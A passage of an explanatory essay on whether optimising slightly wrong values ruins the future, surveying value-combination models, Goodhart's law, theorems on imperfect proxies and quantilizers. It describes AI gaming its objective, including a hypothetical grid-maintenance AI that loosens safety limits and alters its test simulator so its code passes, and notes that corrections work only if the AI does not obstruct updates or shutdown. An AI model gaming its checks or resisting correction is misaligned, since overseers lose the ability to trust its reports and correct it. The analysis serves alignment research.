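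Armstrong uses a third rule in *On the fragility of values*. V has a hundred components, including friendship, love and autonomy, and equals the lowest of them. If the programmers forget autonomy, the AI doesn't try to raise it above zero, so V is probably zero too. The table applies all three rules to the model with ten goods. Its last column assumes that the AI's other plans happen to spend 1% of the budget on the omitted good.

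| How the goods combine | Share of best V if the omitted good gets nothing | Share of best V if it gets 1% of the budget by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest yield | 0% | 32% |

By-products make a large difference under the last two rules. Under the product rule, a tenth of the ideal spending on the missing good is enough to save almost half the value. One commenter on *On the fragility of values* thinks an AI would often produce some of a missing good as a by-product. People produce a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to, and an AI might likewise allow autonomy because it was useful for something else. Armstrong replies that most things nobody aims at don't get made, and that industry mass-produces only a few of all the possible molecules. The answer probably varies from value to value, since knowledge is useful for almost any goal but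 a paperclip maximiser has no obvious use for friendship.

Leaving out one value can remove most of the total even when the goods are added together. If one good counts ten times as much as each of the other nine, omitting it removes 71% of the total. Omitting boredom can also cause a large loss. The square roots in the sum above represent boredom, because they make more of the same good worth less and less. Suppose the AI's goal includes all ten goods but lacks the square roots. The AI then spends everything on whichever good it rates slightly above the others, and V falls from 3.16 to 1, a loss of 68%. With a thousand goods, the loss would be 97%. Leaving out boredom, Yudkowsky's first example, can therefore remove nearly all of a future's value even if values simply add up.

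All these losses stop at zero. Leaving out the aversion to suffering could take V lower, and a later section covers that case.

### Which futures come close to the best

Whether human values actually combine by multiplication is an ethical question. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill support their product model with examples. A future of happy, free clones might fall far short of the ideal because it lacked diversity. A future of varied, happy engineered drones might also fall far short because the drones lacked autonomy. They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person is one problem away from the best life available today, but their wellbeing may be much closer to that of an average person.

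In one model, a future's value is the product of N factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected value of the future is 1/2ᴺ, which is about 0.03 with five factors. In the five-factor case, a future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile, which stands for the best that people could feasibly achieve, scores about 0.48. A future better than three quarters of the alternatives therefore has only about 7% of the value of the best feasible one.

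These figures depend on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to get one of them right may well be more likely to get the others right. In the extreme case where all five factors are always equal, the expected product is 1/6, more than five times the figure for independent factors. The model also leaves out any attempt to raise the factors. An AI that optimised four of the five would push those four close to 1, and the result would depend on what value its plans happened to give the fifth.

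Moorhouse and MacAskill list many flaws that could each spoil a future in which everyone is rich and gets most of what they want. For instance, its inhabitants might treat conscious digital beings as property or ban the most valuable goods as unnatural. If they have the wrong theory of wellbeing, they might fill the universe with blissful "happiness machines" that have no autonomy and never grow. This resembles Yudkowsky's second example, except that here people make the mistake. Conversely, if conscious experience is all that matters, a civilisation devoted to achievement, friendship and art might be a tremendous waste of resources.

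The next part of the essay is about which moral views make great futures rare. In the essay, a future is "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best feasible one. A moral view is "fussy" if, by its standards, mostly great futures are very unlikely, say below 1%, assuming humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome. A view is "easygoing" if a wide range of futures count as mostly great.

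On some views, value grows in proportion to the resources put into good things. These views are fussy because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. People would also have to use those galaxies in nearly the best way, and the best uses may be far better than the rest. In one survey the essay cites, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

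A natural way to avoid this is to put a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, including any alien civilisations, it changes little, because humanity's share is so small that value still grows almost in proportion to resources. A ceiling on humanity's own contribution would help, but the result then depends on how we weigh good things against bad ones. Suppose we score the two separately, with a symmetrical ceiling on each, and one happy solar system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling on good. One miserable solar system then gets halfway to the ceiling on bad, so a civilisation spread across 10²² stars would fail to be mostly great if there were misery around just one of them.

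The only easygoing view is one that first subtracts the bad from the good and then caps the result at a low level. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this view implausible, partly because it implies that a tiny change in the balance of good and bad across millions of galaxies could turn a future no better than extinction into a eutopia. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

The conclusion of "No Easy Eutopia" is weaker than Yudkowsky's, because the paper measures futures against the best feasible one. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, with minimal suffering among animals and digital minds. In one illustration, a moral view that sets no upper limit on value gives this future 0.0001 of the best feasible value, while views that set a limit give it 0.8. The difference comes entirely from the moral view,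 since no AI has left out a value in this example. Anyone who accepts the lower figure has to prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of the common-sense utopia. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the view that produces that figure.

The stakes are large if the fussy views are right. In the essay that opens the series, Forethought's MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of what it could. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating extinction risk would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, to the expected value of the future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

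### Slightly different values at the extremes

Carlsmith describes fragility more generally as the idea that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to lead to worthless or horrible places. The closest thing to a formal argument he has found is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once somebody aims at it. The AI's goal U may agree well with the true values V among the outcomes people normally consider, but a very powerful AI searches a far larger space, where the agreement breaks down. In that space, knowing that an outcome has the highest possible U gives no information about its V, so the best guess for its V is the average over all possible outcomes. Since most arrangements of matter are worth nothing to people, the expected result is a future worth about nothing.

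He says this argument isn't conclusive, because it needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. The theorems about proxies in the next section supply part of that account. In the additive model above, the agreement never breaks down, since the outcome that was best for nine goods was still 95% as good as possible for all ten. The argument also depends on how someone values a random arrangement of matter. A person who cared only about preventing suffering might be content with a universe of rocks or paperclips.

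The argument also applies to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with a life inside an experience machine that simulates whatever its user wants. If they still held those views after reflection, their ideal future would, on Yudkowsky's account, be as worthless as a paperclip maximiser's. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that moral systems agree about everyday cases, such as stealing from the poor, because people built them all to fit those cases. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might recommend covering the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

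Even two hedonists might disagree about which state of mind is the best pleasure, and each would see a universe devoted to the other's choice as a waste. A book or a love affair might slightly change someone's values, and then they couldn't trust their future self with the universe either.

One could avoid this conclusion by claiming that nearly all people would reach the same values if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith regards this as a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Humans share genes, brain structure and much of their upbringing, but he points out that nobody has shown these similarities to be sufficient for convergence.

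He nevertheless thinks that a great many people, given control of the universe, would produce something far better than paperclips. If he is right, then either people's considered values are extremely similar or small differences in values do less damage than the general argument implies. The second possibility would also be good news about AI systems, at least those that end up with slightly distorted human values rather than a goal as alien as making paperclips.

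### Shared power, respect and cheap goals

Carlsmith thinks much of the alarm comes from imagining that a single agent becomes dictator of everything within reach. People with different values live together today, partly because laws and rival powers prevent any one person from gaining that much control.

The model with ten goods shows when sharing power would help. Suppose ten AIs each control a tenth of the budget, and each ignores a different good. Every good then receives money from the other nine AIs, for a total of 0.1 of the budget, which is the ideal amount. If all ten AIs ignore the same good, it gets nothing, and sharing power doesn't help. Sharing power may also fail if each AI uses its share to build a separate world, because each world would lack one good. If value multiplies within each world, they would all be worthless.

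Carlsmith himself warns about AIs that all ignore the same things. A world of competing staple-maximisers and thumbtack-maximisers may be better than one filled with paperclips, but he asks how much better, and whether the humans in it are still dead. He thinks agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, though they don't need to rule. A commenter on the essay adds that powerful agents with different values aren't always a threat. If they were, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, but the commenter doubts that people would be better off sharing the Earth with 800 million others instead of 8 billion. The commenter accepts that the comparison with population growth would fail if AIs were warlike or banded together against humans, which they might be.

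Another possibility is that an AI has the wrong goal but still respects other people. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans whose main wish is to spend their money on paperclips. What they most want to do with matter is as pointless as what the paperclip maximiser wants, but a liberal society would have little reason to object to them. Carlsmith uses the example to separate the fear that AI will kill people and take what is theirs from the fear that it will steer the future towards something worthless.

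Respect for other people's lives and property addresses the first fear but does much less about the second, because a law-abiding paperclip-lover who came to own most of the galaxies could still fill them with paperclips. An AI might also lack this respect. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AIs won't have it by default in any form people would like. Respect is also hard to define. Carlsmith asks, for instance, whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and how a theory of boundaries should treat taxation.

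People might also get a good future from an AI that wanted something else, if its goal took few resources to satisfy. An AI that wanted a million paperclips and had no use for more could leave almost everything to others, although it might use a lot of resources to check its count. Carlsmith mentions a similar hope that humans' selfish desires will saturate and leave room for more impartial ones. He asks whether AI developers could make an AI's values saturate too, if saturation makes people safer.

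Even an AI with an unlimited appetite for paperclips might leave people a good deal if it cared about them slightly. Suppose it gives a fraction h of all resources to people, uses the rest for paperclips, and maximises

(1 − h) + 0.01√h.

The second term represents the AI's concern for people, which has only a hundredth of the weight. The maximum is at h = 0.000025, or one part in 40,000, which is half a million out of 20 billion galaxies. But if the AI's concern for people grows in direct proportion to what they receive, so that the second term is 0.01h, the best choice is h = 0, and people get nothing. The outcome therefore depends on how values combine in the AI's goal as well as in V.

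Whether half a million galaxies is a good result depends on which of the moral views described earlier we use to judge it. It could be nearly as good as having everything on an easygoing view, but if value grows in proportion to resources, humanity has still lost more than 99.99% of the value it could have achieved.

### A complete goal with something added

Armstrong's model, in which V is the lowest of a hundred components, shows that an AI can do well by V while also pursuing something else. He grants that forgetting one component is disastrous, but then considers an AI that maximises V + W, where V is complete and W is some unrelated extra whose value always lies between 0 and 1. Call the best outcome for V x*, and the outcome the AI chooses x′. Since the AI chose x′,

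V(x′) + W(x′) ≥ V(x*) + W(x*).

W can differ by at most 1 between the two outcomes, so V(x′) is at least V(x*) − 1. If the best possible future has a V of 1,000, the extra goal reduces V by at most 0.1%.

"Slightly different values" can therefore mean values with similar descriptions or values that give similar scores. A goal without autonomy differs from V by only one item on a list of a hundred, but the two give completely different scores to a world without autonomy. V + W may have a much longer description than V, since W can be arbitrarily complicated, but its scores never differ from V's by more than 1. Armstrong concludes in *On the fragility of values* that values are fragile while someone is defining them and fairly robust once the definition is complete.

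The guarantee requires W to stay small compared with V. If W were the number of paperclips, with no upper limit, it could outweigh V completely. The result also doesn't help anyone who can't write V down. A commenter objects to the rule of taking the lowest component, because an AI that followed it might refuse to improve nearly everything in the world if doing so slightly reduced whatever was scarcest.

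A commenter on the essay argues that the fragility comes from trying to install all of human value at once. Someone who memorises a 12-digit telephone number before writing it down will probably make a mistake, but someone who writes down each digit on hearing it, and can ask for corrections, will probably get it right. Similarly, people teach children good enough ethics by correcting them over many years. Even MIRI accepts that if an AI works out its goal by studying people, small differences in its builders' intentions may not matter much. But correction works only while the AI accepts it, and in Armstrong's world without autonomy, the AI doesn't let anyone complain.

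## What has been proved about optimising an imperfect objective

The model with ten goods covers only one made-up version of V. Other researchers have defined what counts as a proxy and proved more general theorems about what happens to V when a powerful AI optimises a proxy. These theorems are precise versions of Goodhart's law.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", and applies Goodhart's law to AI benchmarks. A benchmark score tracks an AI's ability only while nobody optimises for it. If a model trains on data that includes the test questions, its score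 rises even if its ability does not.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar effect by training AI systems increasingly hard against a proxy for human judgement. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that the "true" score came from another fixed AI model that stood in for human judges. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training, but the proxy becomes unreliable once the AI produces outputs unlike those the proxy was built on, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

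Goodhart's law has exceptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that when an AI maximises a proxy that correlates with V in ordinary cases, V may or may not end up high. The result depends on the proxy, the available choices and the environment, so a theorem has to make assumptions about all three.

### When the proxy leaves out an attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. A robot optimises a proxy U that covers only J of them. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum. The robot starts from the present state of the world and changes it gradually until U is as high as these limits allow.

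Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

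Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and none of them can go below 0, so V starts at 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, V rises to a peak of 20, where all four attributes equal 5. The system has no reason to stop there, so it continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0, which leaves V at 14.1, lower than at the start.

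The paper's first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and raise U further by using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable.

The main theorem shows that much larger losses can occur under a condition called compactness, which roughly means that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any level of V, however low, the robot will eventually push V below it if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. Compactness tends to hold when attributes have diminishing returns, so that each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less to V than the one before.

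Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives a smaller example of how this happens. V is happiness x plus beauty y, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has x = y = 3.32, so V is 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone and beauty can't go below 0, the robot ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, so V is 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the robot gives up ten more units of beauty to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and V drops to −5.68. If beauty can fall to −100, V drops to about −96. Happiness can never exceed 4.32, but the robot will give up any amount of beauty to get slightly closer to that limit.

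The model doesn't assign a utility to extinction, so the negative numbers in this example don't show that the outcome is worse than extinction. Whether it is depends on which attribute the proxy omits. The minimum for friendship or knowledge is presumably none, so omitting one of them leads at worst to an empty future. Suffering could increase enormously, so omitting freedom from suffering might make the future far worse than an empty one. However, the proof also requires that lowering an attribute always frees resources for the proxy. An AI might save resources by neglecting the welfare of the minds that work for it, but beyond some point more suffering would require extra minds and the energy to run them. The AI would then have no reason to cause more, so the theorem doesn't support a prediction of unlimited suffering.

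### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up would help. One is to have the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that it can raise a well-designed proxy only by raising V. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

The other is for a person to regularly give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This doesn't protect against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The safest policy with that robot is to switch it off immediately. The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for the proxy. At each update, the person builds the proxy from the J attributes for which a unit of resources currently adds most to V. As long as the robot makes only small changes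 between updates, every gain in the proxy also increases V.

In Neth's example, suppose the world starts with a happiness of 1 and a beauty of 4, so V is 5. At this point, extra happiness takes far fewer resources to produce than extra beauty, and the person tells the robot to maximise happiness. V rises until both equal 3.32. The person then has to stop the robot, because each further unit of happiness means losing more than one unit of beauty.

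With more attributes, this method can stall before V reaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining it with the constant-attribute remedy brings V to its maximum if the person always chooses as the proxy the attributes that are most and least valuable per unit of resources. Both methods require the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and not to obstruct the updates.

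Neth objects that these remedies assume the original problem is already solved. People use proxies because some attributes are hard or impossible to measure. Choosing the right attributes at each step requires measuring all of them and knowing how much each contributes to V, and someone who could do that might not need a proxy.

He suggests a less demanding policy called "chill optimization", which is to run the AI on the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy. People need to know only whether V is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult, since harm may be delayed and V might fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. The AI also has to let people switch it off.

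### How bad the outcome has to be

Neth accepts that optimising a proxy drives omitted attributes to their minimum, but he thinks compactness is the wrong condition for calling the result bad. One reason is that the theorem applies only if the minimums are low enough, and they might not be. In his example where beauty cannot fall below 0, a robot that starts with 2 units of each attribute raises V from 4 to 4.25, so optimising the proxy improves the world even though compactness holds.

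His other reason is that compactness can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get. If V has a lower limit, the world can keep changing without V ever falling below it. But a proxy can still do harm in such a world. Putting the example's V through an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1 breaks compactness but doesn't change the best state or the robot's final state.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute omitted from the proxy is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. When it holds, an AI that optimises the proxy for long enough makes the world worse than it was at the start. In the example, Actual Balance holds if happiness and beauty both start at 3, because V is then 6 and no state without beauty scores above 4.25. It fails if both start at 2.

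This version needs only a ranking of states, not exact numbers for V. It also makes a weaker prediction, that the final state will be worse than the present. That state could still be a good future on the scale where extinction is zero. Like the theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, this version describes only where the process ends, not how much optimisation can be done before V begins to fall.

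Neth also points out that a proxy can be imperfect without omitting anything. If V is a weighted sum of happiness and beauty and nobody knows the weights, someone might use the unweighted sum instead. Or a proxy might measure something people don't care about that usually accompanies what they do care about. The theorems about omitted attributes don't apply directly to a proxy that includes every attribute but weights them wrongly.

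### Proxies that pass a strict test

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that are close to V overall. In their scenario, researchers train an AI until its objective U passes a test of similarity to V and then let it optimise the world. Cross and colleagues ask whether any U could pass the test and still lead to disaster.

In their definition, an optimiser starts with a probability for every possible state of the world and shifts those probabilities according to U and the optimiser's power k. When k is 0, the probabilities don't change. As k increases, the expected value of U never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where U is close to its maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(kU(x)) and then rescales the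 results so they add up to 1.

The paper calls U catastrophic if, as k grows, every optimiser of this kind drives the expected V down to the V of the worst available state, whatever the starting probabilities. It calls U η-catastrophic if the expected V ends up at or below a chosen level η.

In one example, two trains approach a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. People prefer both trains to go straight ahead. An unnecessary turn delays a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

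| Setting of the switches | V | A catastrophic U |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

U and V agree on three of the four states. If a Boltzmann optimiser starts with all four equally likely, the expected V is initially 0.50. At k = 10 the chance of a crash is 70% and the expected V is 0.26. At k = 50 the chance of a crash is over 99%.

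Theorem 4.1 generalises the example to any finite number of states. If V differs between states and is always below 1, the perfect score, then a catastrophic U can pass any test that allows even one error. In the proof, U is V with the worst state's score changed to 1. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so the researchers would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million.

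Theorem 4.2 covers the case in which some states are perfect and V takes at least three different values. A catastrophic U must then be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other, because otherwise an optimiser could settle on a perfect state. If 10,000 of a million states are perfect, U must be wrong about at least 10,001 states, or about 1% of the total. At the railway junction, changing the V of the best setting from 0.9 to 1.0 would raise the minimum error rate from one in four to one in two. The pessimistic result therefore depends partly on whether any state is perfect.

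### The thin spike

Theorem 5.1 extends the result to a world that varies continuously, such as one described by the positions of atoms in a box. The test now allows U to differ from V by a small amount everywhere and by a large amount in a small fraction of cases. However strict these two limits are, some catastrophic U passes the test.

The proof constructs U by adding a thin spike to V at the worst state, which raises U there to 1. Everywhere else U stays close to V, but it must be slightly below 1 at the states people consider perfect so that the spike is the only highest point. Making the spike thinner reduces the chance that a test will sample it, but a powerful enough optimiser still finds it because it is the highest point.

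Testing the AI at low power might not reveal the problem. Suppose there are a million equally likely states. Half have a V of 0.8 and the rest have 0.4, except for one disastrous state with a V of 0. U equals V in every state except the disastrous one, where U is 1. For a Boltzmann optimiser, the expected V is 0.60 at k = 0 and rises to 0.80 at k = 20, where the chance of disaster is about one in 9,000. At k = 100 the chance of disaster is 99.9%, and the expected V is about 0.001.

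These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training tends to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the spiked function as not particularly natural and saying they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability for each U that training might produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but this preference alone doesn't determine these probabilities, because they also depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

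The spike's location at the worst state is also an arbitrary feature of the construction. A spike of the same width could be at any other state, including a good one. If errors in U were random, the highest spike would most likely be at a typical state, and if an AI were rearranging matter in unfamiliar ways, a typical state might be an empty future.

A catastrophe in this paper is the worst available state, so it can lie anywhere on the scale with extinction at zero. It is a train crash for the railway AI, but would be far worse than extinction for an AI that could fill galaxies with suffering minds. The theorems apply to both cases and provide no evidence about which states an AI will be able to reach.

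### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

The same paper discusses Neth's case of a proxy that includes every attribute but weighs them differently from V. An AI optimising this proxy will always improve one attribute when it can do so without worsening the others, so it ends up on the frontier, the set of states where improving any attribute means worsening another.

When the attributes have limits, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a V of η or less (Theorem 6.1). In Neth's example, the worst states on the frontier are the two corners, where V is 4.25. The ideal is 6.64, so no choice of weights can lose more than 36% of it.

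For example, an AI might buy the ingredients and prepare the meals for a restaurant, with a goal that gives weight to both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. For some weights, the plan that scores highest is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Including both attributes in the goal doesn't guarantee the compromise the owners may have hoped for.

An AI with the wrong weights reaches the worst available state only if that state is on the frontier, which requires an unusual set of possibilities. A universe that is bad in every respect is never on the frontier if another possible universe is better in every respect. But a universe with a great deal of suffering could be on the frontier if it was outstanding in other respects. The theorem therefore allows outcomes below zero if suffering has enough weight in V.

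### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. Their theorem applies to objectives that score outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance. They assume that V lies between −1 and 1, and that the AI knows its environment well enough to choose the plan with the highest expected U.

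They compare the AI's performance with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best that an AI could expect to achieve without information about either its environment or people's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with a random, untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was. The "primordial value" is the value that results when a superintelligent AI optimises an objective unrelated to V. They expect this to be near zero, because such an AI is competent enough to rearrange the world. They set a safety threshold between the two baselines and call any result below it a catastrophe.

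The lower bound on the information in U depends on three quantities. The threshold t is the expected V that counts as safe. The baseline term b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, a measure of how much V varies when the AI pursues an unrelated goal. Attainability, p, is the highest average chance that a capable AI could bring about any one specified outcome, before anyone knows what the environment will allow. The bound is

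bits ≥ (1/p) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))].

Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million. A baseline term of 0.001 would result if about four outcomes in a million had a value of 1 and the rest had a value of 0. The expression in square brackets is then

0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5005) = 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98.

Multiplying by a million gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

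A simplified case shows why the numbers multiply. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the objective must rank a good outcome first in about half of the groups. Without information, the chance that a good outcome ranks first in any one group is about one in a thousand. Raising that chance to one half takes about 4 bits per group, or about 4 million bits in total.

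| Threshold | Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 66 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 92 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a thousand | 0.5 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a billion | 500 megabytes |

Attainability has by far the largest effect on the answer. Dividing it by a thousand multiplies the answer by a thousand, while dividing the baseline term by a thousand only slightly more than doubles it. Even 500 megabytes is small compared with AI training datasets, although only the data that carries information about people's preferences counts towards the total.

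Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure. They consider an AI that writes and runs software for a company, and suggest that describing one complete outcome, including all future prompts and logs, might take terabytes. A contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes, which would take millions or billions of terabytes. But the bound includes only the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than a complete description of it. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits. For the expression in square brackets to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

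### Whether one good outcome says anything about another

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good provides no information about any other, even one that differs by a single atom. In reality, someone who knows that a blackout on Tuesday would be bad can infer that a blackout on Wednesday would be bad too. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into categories. All outcomes in a category have the same value, but the values of different categories are still independent.

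The bound has the same form in this version, except that p is now the chance that the AI can reach at least one outcome in a category. The paper argues that p could remain tiny, because similar outcomes might all be attainable or all unattainable. That is plausible for narrow categories. But if a category is broad, such as all futures in which people are alive and free, a capable AI could probably reach at least one of them in almost any environment. If p is close to 1, the bound falls to about 4 bits.

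The theorem shows that an objective must contain a great deal of information if good outcomes are rare, individually hard to reach and have little in common. It doesn't establish how much information a real objective needs. Those who think human values have simple general patterns will reject the condition that good outcomes have little in common, while those who think values consist of many unrelated facts will find it more plausible.

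The theorem also assumes that attainability is unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an objective the AI keeps updating could do better than one fixed in advance, because the AI might learn about people's preferences from the world itself or by asking questions as it works.

Catastrophic outcomes in this model typically have a value near zero, which corresponds to an empty future if most arrangements of matter are worthless. They can also have a value above zero, because with a threshold of 0.5 an outcome worth 0.4 counts as a catastrophe. The paper notes that an AI pursuing the negated reward would typically do far worse than one with an unrelated goal, but it is not concerned with that kind of failure. The model also assumes, for simplicity, that the primordial value is not negative, which means that an AI with an unrelated goal does no worse than zero on average.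 The model therefore can't be used to argue that such an AI would cause little suffering.

### Limited power can be safe and useful

Another theorem in the same paper concerns an AI that optimises U with a penalty for departing from default behaviour. A parameter λ, the optimisation pressure, sets the weight of U relative to the penalty. When λ is 0, the AI keeps to the default, and as λ grows, it approaches full optimisation of U.

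Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits of information people provide, there is some objective containing no more than that amount, and some positive λ, for which the AI does better than the default. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, requires only that some default behaviours work out better than others. The proof uses an objective made of a scaled-down copy of V plus random noise. A little pressure favours behaviours that are better on average, because the noise is as likely to raise a behaviour's score as to lower it. Under strong pressure, the AI would pick the behaviour whose score the noise raised most.

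With this penalty, the AI shifts probabilities exactly as the Boltzmann optimiser does. In the example with a million states, a k of 20 was useful and a k of 100 was disastrous. Goldilocks' law guarantees that a useful setting exists for some objective, but it doesn't provide a way to find that setting or to work out how much would be gained.

Developers already use similar methods. They often penalise a language model during training for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether their result applies once training is over. A deployed model with fixed parameters isn't explicitly optimising any objective, although it might behave as if it were.

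The paper gives an example of why some limit on an AI's power might be preferable to correcting its objective case by case. An AI maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. An AI that took random actions would be unlikely to cause a blackout, because it would be too incompetent even to get a code change accepted.

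### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits optimisation differently. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the idea in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The AI begins with a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by U and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

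The method limits hidden harm because it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If a human's ordinary conduct has an expected hidden harm of 1, a 0.1-quantilizer's is at most 10. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on hidden harm achieves a higher U.

Suppose an AI with the flawed objective from the million-state example can choose any of the states, and the base distribution makes them equally likely. A full optimiser is certain to choose the disastrous state. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from 100,000 states, of which 99,999 have a V of 0.8 and one is the disaster, so its chance of disaster is one in 100,000.

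This limit applies however bad the disaster is. If a human's ordinary conduct had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a future worse than extinction, a 0.01-quantilizer would have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so. Quantilizers require only that the base distribution is reasonably safe, so nobody needs to know what V is.

The limit applies only to a single choice. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten choices in a row, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was for the human. MIRI acknowledges that standard quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The result also depends heavily on the base distribution.

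Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies another weakness. The guarantee requires a limit on how much better an action can be than U indicates. Without that limit, people's ordinary conduct might seem safe on average only because rare hidden benefits offset rare hidden disasters. A quantilizer might make the disasters more likely while leaving out the benefits. In that case, only imitating people exactly provides a guarantee. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

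Carey tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks with deliberately flawed objectives. In a pinball game, for instance, the AI could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers outperformed a full optimiser on all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than plain imitation at making a robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. The theoretical guarantee held only for the pinball task.

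The essay *when to use quantilization* expresses doubt that the guarantee would cover a fully general, autonomous AI, because such an AI's actions could have complicated effects, good or bad, on everything within reach. It presents quantilizers as more promising for limited tasks in which doing slightly better than a human is enough and people have written down or demonstrated everything important.

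## Whether AI systems can learn values that nobody can write down

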